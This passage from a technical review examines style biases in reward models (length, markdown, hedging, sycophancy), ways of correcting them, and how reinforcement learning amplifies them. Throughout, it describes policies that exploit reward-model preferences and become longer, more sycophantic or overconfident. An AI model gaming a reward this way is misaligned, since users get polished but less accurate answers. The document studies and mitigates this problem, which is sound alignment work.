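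The first stage covered up to a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from the v0.2 set. Language models described what a good answer to each prompt needed, and human annotators judged the responses. Annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before accepting it. They could consult language models but made the final decision themselves.

In each round, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones. It then retrieved new pairs similar to the verified ones, taking more for those on which the model did worse. If the model ranked a verified pair wrongly, the team retrieved eight similar pairs. Otherwise it retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. For example, it retrieved four pairs when p was 0.6 and one when p was 0.95. Several language models labelled the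 new pairs by vote, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage used no human labour. The best reward model from the first stage checked the remaining pairs, and language models re-judged those where its prediction differed from the label. The team also trained a second reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its label agreed with this second model and with either the language models or the first reward model. This left 26 million pairs in all.

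The annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a per cent of the final set, so nearly all the preferences still came from models.

Filtering with a reward model could preserve that model's biases, because it keeps the labels that match the model's scores. When Kunlun checked samples by hand, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two-model filter kept and 92% of those it reversed, compared with 69% and 57% when the first-generation Llama model was the filter. The two-model filter did much better, but the check doesn't show whether its remaining errors favour long or formatted answers.

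Kunlun's experiments with parts of the process suggest that human guidance helped most. On an early version of the data, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 without curation, 74.2 with filtering by models alone, and 79.0 with human guidance. Adding the rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 83.0.

Without tools, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the starting model by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points under the full procedure. Someone who can't check an answer has to go by how it reads, so the searches and code runs may have made the labels less dependent on style. Consistent with this, reward models trained only on Chatbot Arena votes predicted other human votes better than models trained on any other single public dataset, but averaged only 55.6 and 58.4 on RM-Bench.

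These are all overall scores, however. Liu and colleagues don't give easy and hard accuracy for the partial versions, so the scores don't show which step reduced the style gap. Their only direct remark about style is that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious cues such as text format. They considered this observation under-studied and published no figures for it. If some labels favour brevity and others favour detail for similar prompts, content predicts the winner less well, and a format cue that still predicts it gains influence.

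### Data against base model

Training different base models on the same data can separate the data's influence from the base model's. Wang and colleagues trained four chat models on Skywork's unmodified v0.2 pairs, five times each. The table gives average RM-Bench accuracies, with the correctness margin m and style margin t calculated as before.

| Base model | Easy | Normal | Hard | m | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
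| Gemma 2 2B | 85.8 | 67.2 | 41.5 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 87.7 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 71.5 | 46.6 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The 9-billion-parameter model scores close to Kunlun's own 27-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.9, 71.9 and 42.1 on RM-Bench. The two teams probably averaged their scores differently, but correcting for this by averaging over prompts still gives the smaller model similar scores of 89.3, 72.3 and 46.0. A different team, using different training settings and a base model a third of the size, therefore got almost the same bias from the same pairs.

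The style margin hardly changes between 2 and 27 billion parameters, but in Kunlun's second generation it shrinks with size, from 0.59 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.44 in the largest. Greater capacity seems to reduce style bias only when the labels depend on more than style.

Changing the data on a fixed base has a much larger effect. The first-generation Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B has a style margin of 0.66 and a correctness margin of 0.57. On the same base, the second-generation data lower the style margin to 0.39 and raise the correctness margin to 1.49. The second-generation figures are less certain because the data may overlap with the benchmark, but on this evidence the data matter more than the base for the preferences RM-Bench measures.

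The base model has more influence elsewhere. Trained on the same second-generation data, the 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3 models have similar style margins but different correctness margins (1.49 and 0.96). Padding correct maths answers also reduced the Qwen3 model's accuracy by nearly twice as much as the Llama model's. The preference for "Love" or "Freedom" that Christian and colleagues found also followed the base model rather than the preference data.

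Some of the preference for formatting may also come from the starting model. Wang and colleagues trained every reward model from a chat model, which its developers had already trained to write the kind of answer people expect from an assistant. If all four starting models share a preference for that style, comparing them can't reveal it. Training reward models on the same pairs, but starting from versions without chat training, would show how much of the style margin remains.

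## Removing a bias from a reward model

Developers can correct a style bias in the preference pairs, the hidden state, the reward head or the final score. A good correction reduces the influence of style without changing the influence of correctness or creating the opposite bias. Some of the published tests can't detect whether a correction has created the opposite bias.

### Adding pairs that contradict the bias

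The most direct fix is to add training pairs in which the answer with more of the unwanted feature is rejected. Bharadwaj and colleagues generated pairs in which one answer exaggerates a feature such as jargon, marked that answer as rejected, and fine-tuned reward models on these pairs together with existing data. The average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated answer fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and RewardBench accuracy held steady.

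Miscalibration (disagreement with the human majority) fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. A model can get a drop like this without learning when a feature is appropriate. Suppose a reward model chose the jargon-heavy answer as rarely as people did, 20.9% of the time, but picked those pairs at random. Its disagreement with people on jargon would fall from about 49% to 33%.

RRM, a method for training more robust reward models, builds extra training pairs from the existing preference data, so nobody has to name a feature first. In the *BiasReducer* paper, Liu and colleagues adapted RRM to fine-tune five released reward models. Average accuracy rose by 4.2 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, 4.8 on Arena-StyleConflict and 4.6 on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning on pairs that vary named features raised it by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Both methods lowered InternLM2-7B's score on Arena-StyleConflict, by 1.8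 and 2.5 points. They were baselines for the team's own method, so a team that specialised in either one might get better results.

### Reweighting the pairs already there

Developers can also keep the pairs they have and change how much each one counts. Wang and colleagues did this with their susceptibilities, the estimated effects of each training pair on a benchmark loss. They decided how they wanted the losses to change and worked backwards to a weight for every pair:

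weight of pair j = 1 + α · χⱼᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ d

Here d lists the wanted changes in the benchmark losses, χⱼ lists pair j's effects on those losses, and χ collects these lists for all 74,508 pairs. The matrix inverse corrects for overlap between the losses, and α sets the strength. A pair gains weight if emphasising it would push the losses in the wanted direction. When a weight was negative, the team swapped the pair's labels and used the weight's absolute value.

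The main target was d = (2, −1, −2) for RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard losses. It deliberately includes worse results on easy pairs, where style reveals the right answer. A second target set the easy and hard changes separately for each of five kinds of prompt, for a total of fifteen losses. The table shows averages over five training runs of the Gemma 2 9B model, with the correctness margin m and style margin t calculated as before.

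| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | m | t | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 73.1 |

The three-loss target raised hard accuracy by 14.2 points and removed about two-thirds of the style margin. The team's reweighting by length alone had a much stronger effect, reversing the style gap.

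But the effect varied widely. The style gap fell from 60.6 points to almost zero in chat and didn't change in code. On harmless questions that sound alarming, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the model scored a plainer refusal above a fuller, helpful answer nearly half the time.

Wang's team traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response is a refusal and the chosen one is more than twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 overall, and 27% of them had swapped labels, which taught the model to prefer the refusal. When the team reset their weights to 1, the drop shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard pairs remained. The longer answer was better in many of these pairs, but the target could not represent that. The fifteen-loss target avoided the problem, with a drop of only 1.7 points, but lost more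 on RewardBench 2.

Wang and colleagues built both targets from RM-Bench's own losses, so some of the improvement on RM-Bench comes from optimizing for that benchmark. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets, so neither benchmark is a fully independent check. Reusing the three-loss weights on other base models provides better evidence. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore depend on the model family as well as the data. Computing them took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, before any retraining.

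### Subtracting what length predicts

A much cheaper correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its output:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − b(length of y)

The simplest choice of b is a fixed penalty, such as 0.001 points per character. Post-hoc reward calibration, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead estimates b from the scores. It assumes that a reward is the sum of a quality term and a term that depends only on length. It estimates the length term with locally weighted regression, which fits a curve by giving most weight to answers of similar length. Shinoda and colleagues tested both corrections on two older open reward models using RM-Bench.

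| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| | Fixed penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| | Calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 2.6 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 38.6 |
| | Fixed penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 22.8 |
| | Calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | −20.4 |

Calibration almost eliminated the GRM model's style gap but gave FsfairX a strong preference for plain answers. This reversal does not show in FsfairX's average accuracy, which stayed at 71.3.

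Calibration has an inherent weakness because it fits one curve to answers from many prompts. In the earlier invented example about Australia's capital and refrigerators, a straight line through all six answers rises by 0.009 points per word, although the reward falls by 0.025 points per word within each prompt. Subtracting the line would steepen that fall to 0.034 points per word.

Fein and colleagues found the same problem in real models. On everyday instructions, calibration cut the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After calibration, the within-prompt correlations of all three second-generation Skywork models went from slightly positive to negative, reaching −0.228 for the smallest model.

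### Removing a direction from the hidden state

A correction based only on length treats padding and useful detail the same way, but the network's internal activity might make it possible to separate them. Shinoda and colleagues looked for neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks or bold type. They then fixed those neurons at their median activity, so that the neurons could no longer change the score in response to these features. Most of the neurons are in the network's early layers, which suggests that the model detects these features before it does much processing of meaning.

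The edit changed less than 2% of each model's neurons. On hard pairs, it raised the GRM model's accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered FsfairX's by 0.8, while accuracy on easy pairs changed by half a point for each model. As Shinoda and colleagues stress, their method avoids the trade-off between easy and hard pairs, but largely because it leaves most of the style gap in place.

SteerRM, a 2026 method that suppresses internal features linked to markdown, had a larger effect on the first-generation Skywork Llama model. Wang and colleagues quote results in which the model's hard accuracy rose by 9.2 points and its easy accuracy fell by 5.0.

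Fein and colleagues worked with the last hidden state, just before the reward head. They collected answers with a feature (h⁺) and matching answers without it (h⁻), and took the difference between the two averages as the feature's direction. This is a difference-of-means probe. They then removed each answer's component along that direction, which is called null-space projection:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / length of that difference

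h_new = h − α (p · h) p

Setting the strength α to 1 gives full removal. For example, suppose that padding moves the average hidden state from (2, 3) to (5, 7). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). If the reward head's weights are (2, −2), padding an answer lowers its score by two points on average.

| Answer | h | Score | p · h | h_new | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
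| Correct, concise | (4, 1) | 6 | 3.2 | (2.08, −1.56) | 7.28 |
| Correct, padded | (7, 5) | 4 | 8.2 | (2.08, −1.56) | 7.28 |
| Wrong | (3, 0.5) | 5 | 2.2 | (1.68, −1.26) | 5.88 |

Before the edit, the wrong answer beats the padded correct one. Afterwards, the two correct answers tie, and both beat the wrong one.

With a linear reward head, changing the head's weights from w to w − α(w · p)p gives exactly the same scores. In the example, the new weights would be (2.24, −1.68). The edit therefore changes each score by an amount that depends only on p · h. If correct and wrong answers also differ along p, the edit removes that information too.

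The table shows the effect of full removal on five reward models. The first column gives the change in accuracy when padding lengthens the correct answer, the second gives the accuracy lost when the correct answer opens with a hedge, and the third gives accuracy on RewardBench 2 with several directions removed together.

| Model | Effect of padding | Hedging penalty | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
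| DeBERTa | +34.2 → +0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4 → 25.6 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8 → 68.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4 → 85.4 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −7.5 → −5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4 → 88.9 |

The same procedure weakened DeBERTa's bias toward long answers and the newer models' bias against padding, because it removes the feature's influence whether it raises or lowers the score. The length edit helped the Skywork Llama model least.

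Average RewardBench 2 accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call this no significant loss, but their test only rules out a drop of more than five points. That is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. The Ai2 model and the smallest Skywork model each lost nearly two points, which could matter to someone choosing between models with similar scores.

The hedging result is the strongest. Before the edit, the Skywork Llama model scored the direct version of a correct answer above the hedged version more than 94% of the time, both on questions it ranked correctly and on questions it ranked incorrectly. After the edit, the figures were 65% and 39% respectively. The model's hidden state evidently held some information about whether it would rank a question correctly, but a large, nearly constant penalty for hedging had masked it.

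Fein and colleagues built this probe from the same opening phrase used in the test, though on different questions, so it might detect little more than that phrase. On RewardBench 2, the edit changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain (3.29 versus 2.40 on a ten-point scale). The probe therefore transfers to ordinary answers, but the average effect is modest.

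The correction for length didn't transfer as simply. For everyday instructions, the team fitted a new probe on the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each prompt, instead of on padded maths solutions. Using it lowered the average size of the within-prompt correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04, a much better result than calibration gave. But a developer who wants to remove length bias still has to decide which kind of length difference to collect examples of.

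### When full removal goes too far

Labels such as "confidence: high" show why the strength matters. Fein and colleagues removed the directions associated with the low, medium and high labels, then remeasured how well a model's preferred label tracked whether it had the right answer.

| Model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
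| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| Ai2 Llama-3.1-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for the larger Qwen3 model, making it the best of the five, but cut the Skywork Llama model's correlation by almost two-thirds. The Skywork model's response to the labels already reflected its knowledge fairly well, so removing the directions removed useful information along with any blanket preference for "high".

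Applying the edit at half strength never made a model worse, but it barely improved the Skywork Llama model or the smallest Qwen3 model. The edit involves no training, but choosing the best strength requires questions with known answers.

### Why agreement and phrasing resist a single edit

A direction for agreement with the user is easy to construct by contrasting an answer that repeats the user's suggestion with one that contradicts it. Removing this direction gave inconsistent results. On BigBench, the share of wrong suggestions that the larger Qwen3 model followed fell from 36.5% to 16.0%, but the share of its mistakes that correct suggestions fixed also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. On school maths, the Ai2 model followed wrong suggestions more often after the removal, with the rate rising from 75.6% to 88.7%.

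Some loss of helpful agreement is unavoidable, because a model that ignored users completely could not use their help on questions it can't answer alone. The drop on BigBench therefore doesn't by itself show that the edit failed. The Ai2 model's result on maths is harder to justify this way.

The edit makes the same change to any two answers with the same component along p, so penalising only agreement with mistakes would require a direction that separates it from agreement with facts. Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find such a direction and measured how well they ranked the two kinds of agreement, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored between 0.49 and 0.77, compared with 0.84 to 1.00 for separating padded from concise answers.

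One edit worked well for hedging, even though whether a hedge is appropriate also depends on correctness. It worked because most of the problem was a nearly constant penalty, which a single subtraction can cancel.

Fein and colleagues report no linear edit for model-specific phrasing, so the case against one rests more on reasoning than on a failed attempt. The reward models favoured some language models' phrasing and disfavoured others', so there isn't one "style" direction to remove. Phrasing is also tied to content, and its link to reward may change from prompt to prompt. But classifiers could partly detect phrasing, with scores of 0.66 to 0.85, and removing one direction lowered these to between 0.53 and 0.62. For length, the scores after one removal were between 0.51 and 0.77, so on this test alone phrasing doesn't look harder to remove.

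### Choosing edits for each dataset

Each probe targets a bias the developer picked in advance. Liu and colleagues' method, BiasReducer, prepares edits for seven features and then chooses among them for each new dataset. The features are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. BiasReducer changes only the weights of the reward head.

The team first trained a sparse autoencoder to measure each feature from the hidden state, using 53,678 of Skywork's public v0.2 preference pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes a hidden state with a limited number of active coordinates. The team reserved one coordinate for each feature and tied it to that feature with simple text measurements, such as word counts. For most features, they also used rewrites that add or remove the feature. An extra coordinate captures the changes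 that rewriting tends to cause regardless of which feature is targeted.

The second step finds an edit for each feature a. Writing zₐ for its coordinate,

Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ)

wₐ(λ) = w − λ · (w · Cₐ) / (Cₐ · Cₐ) · Cₐ

The second line has the same form as the probe edit, with Cₐ in place of p. At λ = 1, the edited reward no longer correlates with the feature's coordinate on the source data, and larger values reverse the sign of the correlation. For each feature, the software picks the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out, labelled Skywork pairs by no more than two points.

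Most of the gain depends on using the covariance. When the team instead used the autoencoder's own direction for a feature, the average gains on the three benchmarks fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point each. A direction that describes a feature well isn't necessarily one the reward depends on.

For a new dataset, the software ranks the features once by how strongly the original reward varies with each one and again by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks, so a feature ranked first on one list and third on the other gets a total of 4. Lower totals take priority. The basic version applies only the top edit, while the fuller version combines up to four, subject to the same two-point limit. This step requires the responses and their scores but not the preference labels.

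The table compares the two versions with fine-tuning in the manner of RRM.

| Model and test | Unedited | RRM-style | One edit | Up to four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B** | | | | |
| RM-Bench hard | 60.0 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 66.9 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 22.9 | 30.2 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 73.9 | 77.3 | 75.2 | 75.6 |
| **InternLM2-7B** | | | | |
| RM-Bench hard | 58.3 | 60.8 | 62.7 | 63.9 |
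| Arena-StyleConflict | 50.7 | 48.9 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 57.8 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 63.7 |
| **Mean of five models** | | | | |
| RM-Bench hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

With up to four edits, the average gains are 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. RM-Mistral-7B's gain of 35.8 points raises the Arena average considerably, and the other four models average 13.5. The Skywork model gained only 1.7 points on JudgeBiasBench, less than it gained from fine-tuning.

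On RM-Bench, the improvement is largest where these two models were weakest. InternLM2-7B's accuracy on hard chat pairs rose from 19.1% to 39.9%, while its already good maths result fell by less than a point. Weighting the four domains equally, rather than by number of prompts, raises InternLM2-7B's gain from 5.7 to 9.6 points and the Skywork model's from 7.0 to 8.0.

The Arena gain is harder to interpret because the voter's choice is always the shorter answer. With the edits, InternLM2-7B scored the shorter answer higher in about 70% of the pairs, up from about half. It may now score good short answers more accurately, or it may have acquired a bias towards short answers. The mirror set described earlier and RM-Bench's easy and normal accuracies would help distinguish these explanations, but Liu and colleagues report neither. The Skywork model still scored the longer answer higher in about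 60% of the pairs, so its gain is less likely to come from a reversed bias.

Choosing a separate edit for each dataset helps on some benchmarks but not others. On RM-Bench's hard pairs, reusing the edit that worked best for each model on the source data gained 6.6 points, slightly more than choosing an edit for that dataset. On JudgeBiasBench, the reused edit gained 1.0 point, while choosing edits gained 6.0. But the software chose a separate edit for each of that benchmark's seven subsets, and each subset tests one kind of bias. The best edit is probably less obvious in real data, which mix many biases.

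The feature names may not accurately describe what the features track. For the Skywork model on RM-Bench, the software ranked sycophancy first, and that edit alone raised hard accuracy by 4.4 points. But RM-Bench's rewrites vary length and markdown, not agreement with the user, so the coordinate named sycophancy probably tracks something else that accompanies elaborate answers.

### Labels, retraining and naming the bias

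The methods also differ in what a developer must supply.

| Method | Data needed | Retrains the model? | Bias named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Preference pairs and labelled rewrites | Yes | Yes |
| RRM | Preference pairs | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Preference pairs and a labelled benchmark | Yes | No, but the benchmark must expose it |
| Length calibration | Scores and lengths | No | Yes, length only |
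| Difference-of-means probe | Answers with and without the feature | No | Yes |
| BiasReducer | Labelled pairs and rewrites once, then unlabelled responses | No | Chosen from seven |

A developer who has only a downloaded reward model and a set of answers can use calibration immediately, but risks the reversal seen in FsfairX. A probe needs a few hundred matched examples and suits a narrow, well-understood fault such as the hedging penalty. BiasReducer saves labelling on each new dataset, and 100 pairs per subset led to the same choice of a single edit as the full data 89% of the time. But it can't correct a preference outside its seven features, such as a preference for triple spaces.

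Retraining takes the most resources, but only retraining can teach a model to recognise quality it currently misses. Even the reweighted Gemma model ranked only 53% of same-style code pairs correctly, so removing all of its style bias would still leave its accuracy there close to chance.

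## What optimisation does with a biased or corrected reward

Most of the tests so far score answers written in advance. In use, a reward model changes which answers a policy gives, and optimisation can turn a slight preference in the scores into a large change in the policy's writing.

### How a small score difference grows

Reinforcement learning usually limits how far the policy can move from its starting point, the reference policy. The training algorithm tries to maximise

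average r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets the price of moving. The policy that maximises this objective is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, this means

odds of A over B = odds under π_ref × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

In the Schrödinger's cat example, the long wrong answer scored 4.66 and the short correct one 4.48. Suppose the reference policy writes only these two answers and writes the wrong one 10% of the time. The table shows how often the user would get the wrong answer after optimisation.

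| Method | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No optimisation | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 11.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.1 | 40.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.02 | 99.9% |
| Best-of-4 | 34.4% |
| Best-of-16 | 81.5% |
| Best-of-64 | 99.9% |

The difference of 0.18 multiplies the odds by only 1.2 when β is 1, but by about 8,100 when β is 0.02. Best-of-N selection returns the wrong answer whenever at least one of the N candidates is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N. The size of the score difference doesn't matter there, so a lead of 0.01 would have the same effect as a lead of 0.18.

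Real training stops well short of this optimum, and real policies can write far more than two answers. Optimisation amplifies a preference for correctness in the same way. If the policy could write a long correct answer that scored 4.70, it would end up long but correct. A style preference therefore does the most harm on prompts where the policy can add length or polish more easily than it can get the answer right.

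Training also reinforces only what the policy writes. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gives extra reward for triple spaces between words, but training cannot reinforce them if the policy never writes them.

The optimal policy depends on r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Pairwise accuracy stays the same when all rewards double, so two reward models with identical benchmark scores can produce different policies. A correction that shrinks the spread of the rewards can also weaken training without changing accuracy.

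### Evidence from four PPO-trained policies

RM-Bench (Liu et al.) tested whether reward models with less style bias lead to policies with less style bias. It used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 preference pairs from a different source. Each reward model had a matching policy trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same prompts and settings.

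The team measured the policies' reliance on style with Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark that can adjust its scores for length and markdown. A large drop after the adjustment means that much of a policy's score came from style. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat domain had smaller drops. This is encouraging, but there were only four policies, and the four preference datasets differ in much more than style.

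The team also compared RM-Bench accuracy with the policies' results in maths, code and safety, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. Both reported p-values match a calculation with twelve data points, which would fit four policies in three domains. Points from the same policy aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Even if they were independent, the difference between 0.55 and 0.21 could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for maths and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code answers tend to share one style. That choice is reasonable, but others might have given a different correlation.

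Other experiments give mixed evidence on how well fixed tests predict policies. Lamparth and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-N selection and 0.61 under PPO. A fixed test can therefore be a useful guide when reward models differ in overall quality. However, reward models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different policies, and label noise is a different fault from style bias.

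### Training on an edited reward

The *BiasReducer* experiments compare an original reward model with an edited version of itself, which isolates the effect of the correction much better. Liu and colleagues used RM-Mistral-7B to train two small policies on prompts from Chatbot Arena. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Standard GRPO also divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group, so the overall scale of the rewards matters less than in the formula above.

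For each policy, the two runs used the same prompts, settings and starting weights. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged answers to 100 new prompts. It rated quality from 1 to 10 and separately marked answers that were needlessly long or sycophantic.

| Policy | Training reward | Words | Needlessly long | Sycophantic | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 274 | 53% | 6% | 4.24 |
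| | Original | 331 | 74% | 8% | 4.29 |
| | Edited | 285 | 58% | 4% | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 301 | 66% | 6% | 3.85 |
| | Original | 318 | 70% | 11% | 4.02 |
| | Edited | 291 | 55% | 3% | 4.01 |

With the original reward, Qwen3-4B's answers became 21% longer, with almost no improvement in quality according to the judge. With the edited reward, they became 4% longer. The Llama policy's answers became 6% longer with the original reward and 3% shorter with the edited one, at the same quality.

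With 100 prompts, percentages like those for needless length have a margin of error of about 10 points. The drops of 15 and 16 points between the original and edited rewards are therefore probably real, at least for these runs. The sycophancy differences amount to a few answers, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The same reward model also chose the best of 16, 64 or 256 candidates from each policy. With 256 candidates, editing the reward cut the average length of the chosen answer from 265 to 228 words for Qwen and from 267 to 225 for Llama, with quality almost unchanged. Raising the number of candidates from 16 to 256 made the unedited reward model's choices only 19 words longer for Qwen and 4 words longer for Llama. Selection can only pick from answers the policy already writes, whereas training can keep shifting those answers in the same direction.

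RM-Mistral-7B is a favourable case for the method, since it gained the most from editing on Arena-StyleConflict. The experiments don't show how much a second-generation Skywork model or InternLM2-7B would lengthen a policy's answers, or how much the edit would help.

Liu and colleagues also asked the judge to mark unsupported confidence, but they left it out of their tables for training and selection. It is the feature that got worse in the next experiment.

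### A length penalty on a Skywork reward

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts, with four answers per prompt, β at 0.02 and a limit of 256 tokens per answer. They trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, and left the original ones alone. The reward included a length penalty:

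training reward = Skywork reward − λ · (tokens / 100)

The team ran four random seeds at each of λ = 0, 4 and 8. At λ = 8, an extra 34 tokens lower the reward by 2.72 points. This is a strong penalty, larger than the 2.52 points that the same reward model adds, on average, for invented details about an event that never happened.

The team tested the policy's knowledge with 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, which it answered in its own words. The policy also stated the probability that each answer was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the answers. The team used MMLU as a multiple-choice check.

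| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence ranks right above wrong (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers dropped after "Are you sure?" | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

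AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy.

The strong penalty shortened answers as intended and did not change MMLU accuracy. But the policy also got far more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. These changes between λ = 0 and λ = 8 are statistically significant, although trivia accuracy after the strong penalty could plausibly be from 0.29 to 0.52.

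Lamparth and colleagues connect the result to hedging. Hedges add tokens, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models already score them lower, as Fein and colleagues found for this same Skywork model. At λ = 8, the penalty for a ten-token hedge subtracts a further 0.8 points. Under this account, once the penalty removes the reward for length, the policy gains reward by sounding sure instead.

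The account is plausible but untested, because the team did not measure whether the reward model favours stated confidence in this policy's answers. It also fits the results only partly. Confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so roughly four-fifths of the growth in the gap between them comes from lost accuracy. A preference for confident wording doesn't by itself explain why a policy would lose accuracy on trivia, especially when its multiple-choice accuracy holds up.

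Part of the lost accuracy might come from refusals or badly formatted replies, which the team did not count. The reported figures are weak evidence for this. If accuracy, confidence and calibration error all came from the same answers, the calibration error would be at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8 that gap is 0.43 but the reported error is 0.41, a difference slightly too large to be explained by rounding. The accuracy figure may therefore include some replies without a usable confidence rating.

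The strength of the penalty also matters. Training without it lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, though the 256-token limit restricted their growth. The milder penalty brought the average to 188 tokens, close to the starting length of 192, and none of the harms at that setting is clearly distinguishable from chance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds, and the effects are in the same direction as those at λ = 8. But clear damage appeared only when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

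### What the unpenalised runs say about static audits

In the runs without a penalty, the policy did not become more overconfident. Its stated confidence went from 0.81 to 0.80, and its trivia accuracy stayed at 0.56. One might have expected overconfidence to grow, because this Skywork model strongly prefers direct answers to hedged ones, even when the direct answers are wrong.

The reward model also sometimes favours a user's wrong suggestion. But after training on the unmodified reward, the policy gave up right answers under pressure no more often than before, and possibly slightly less often.

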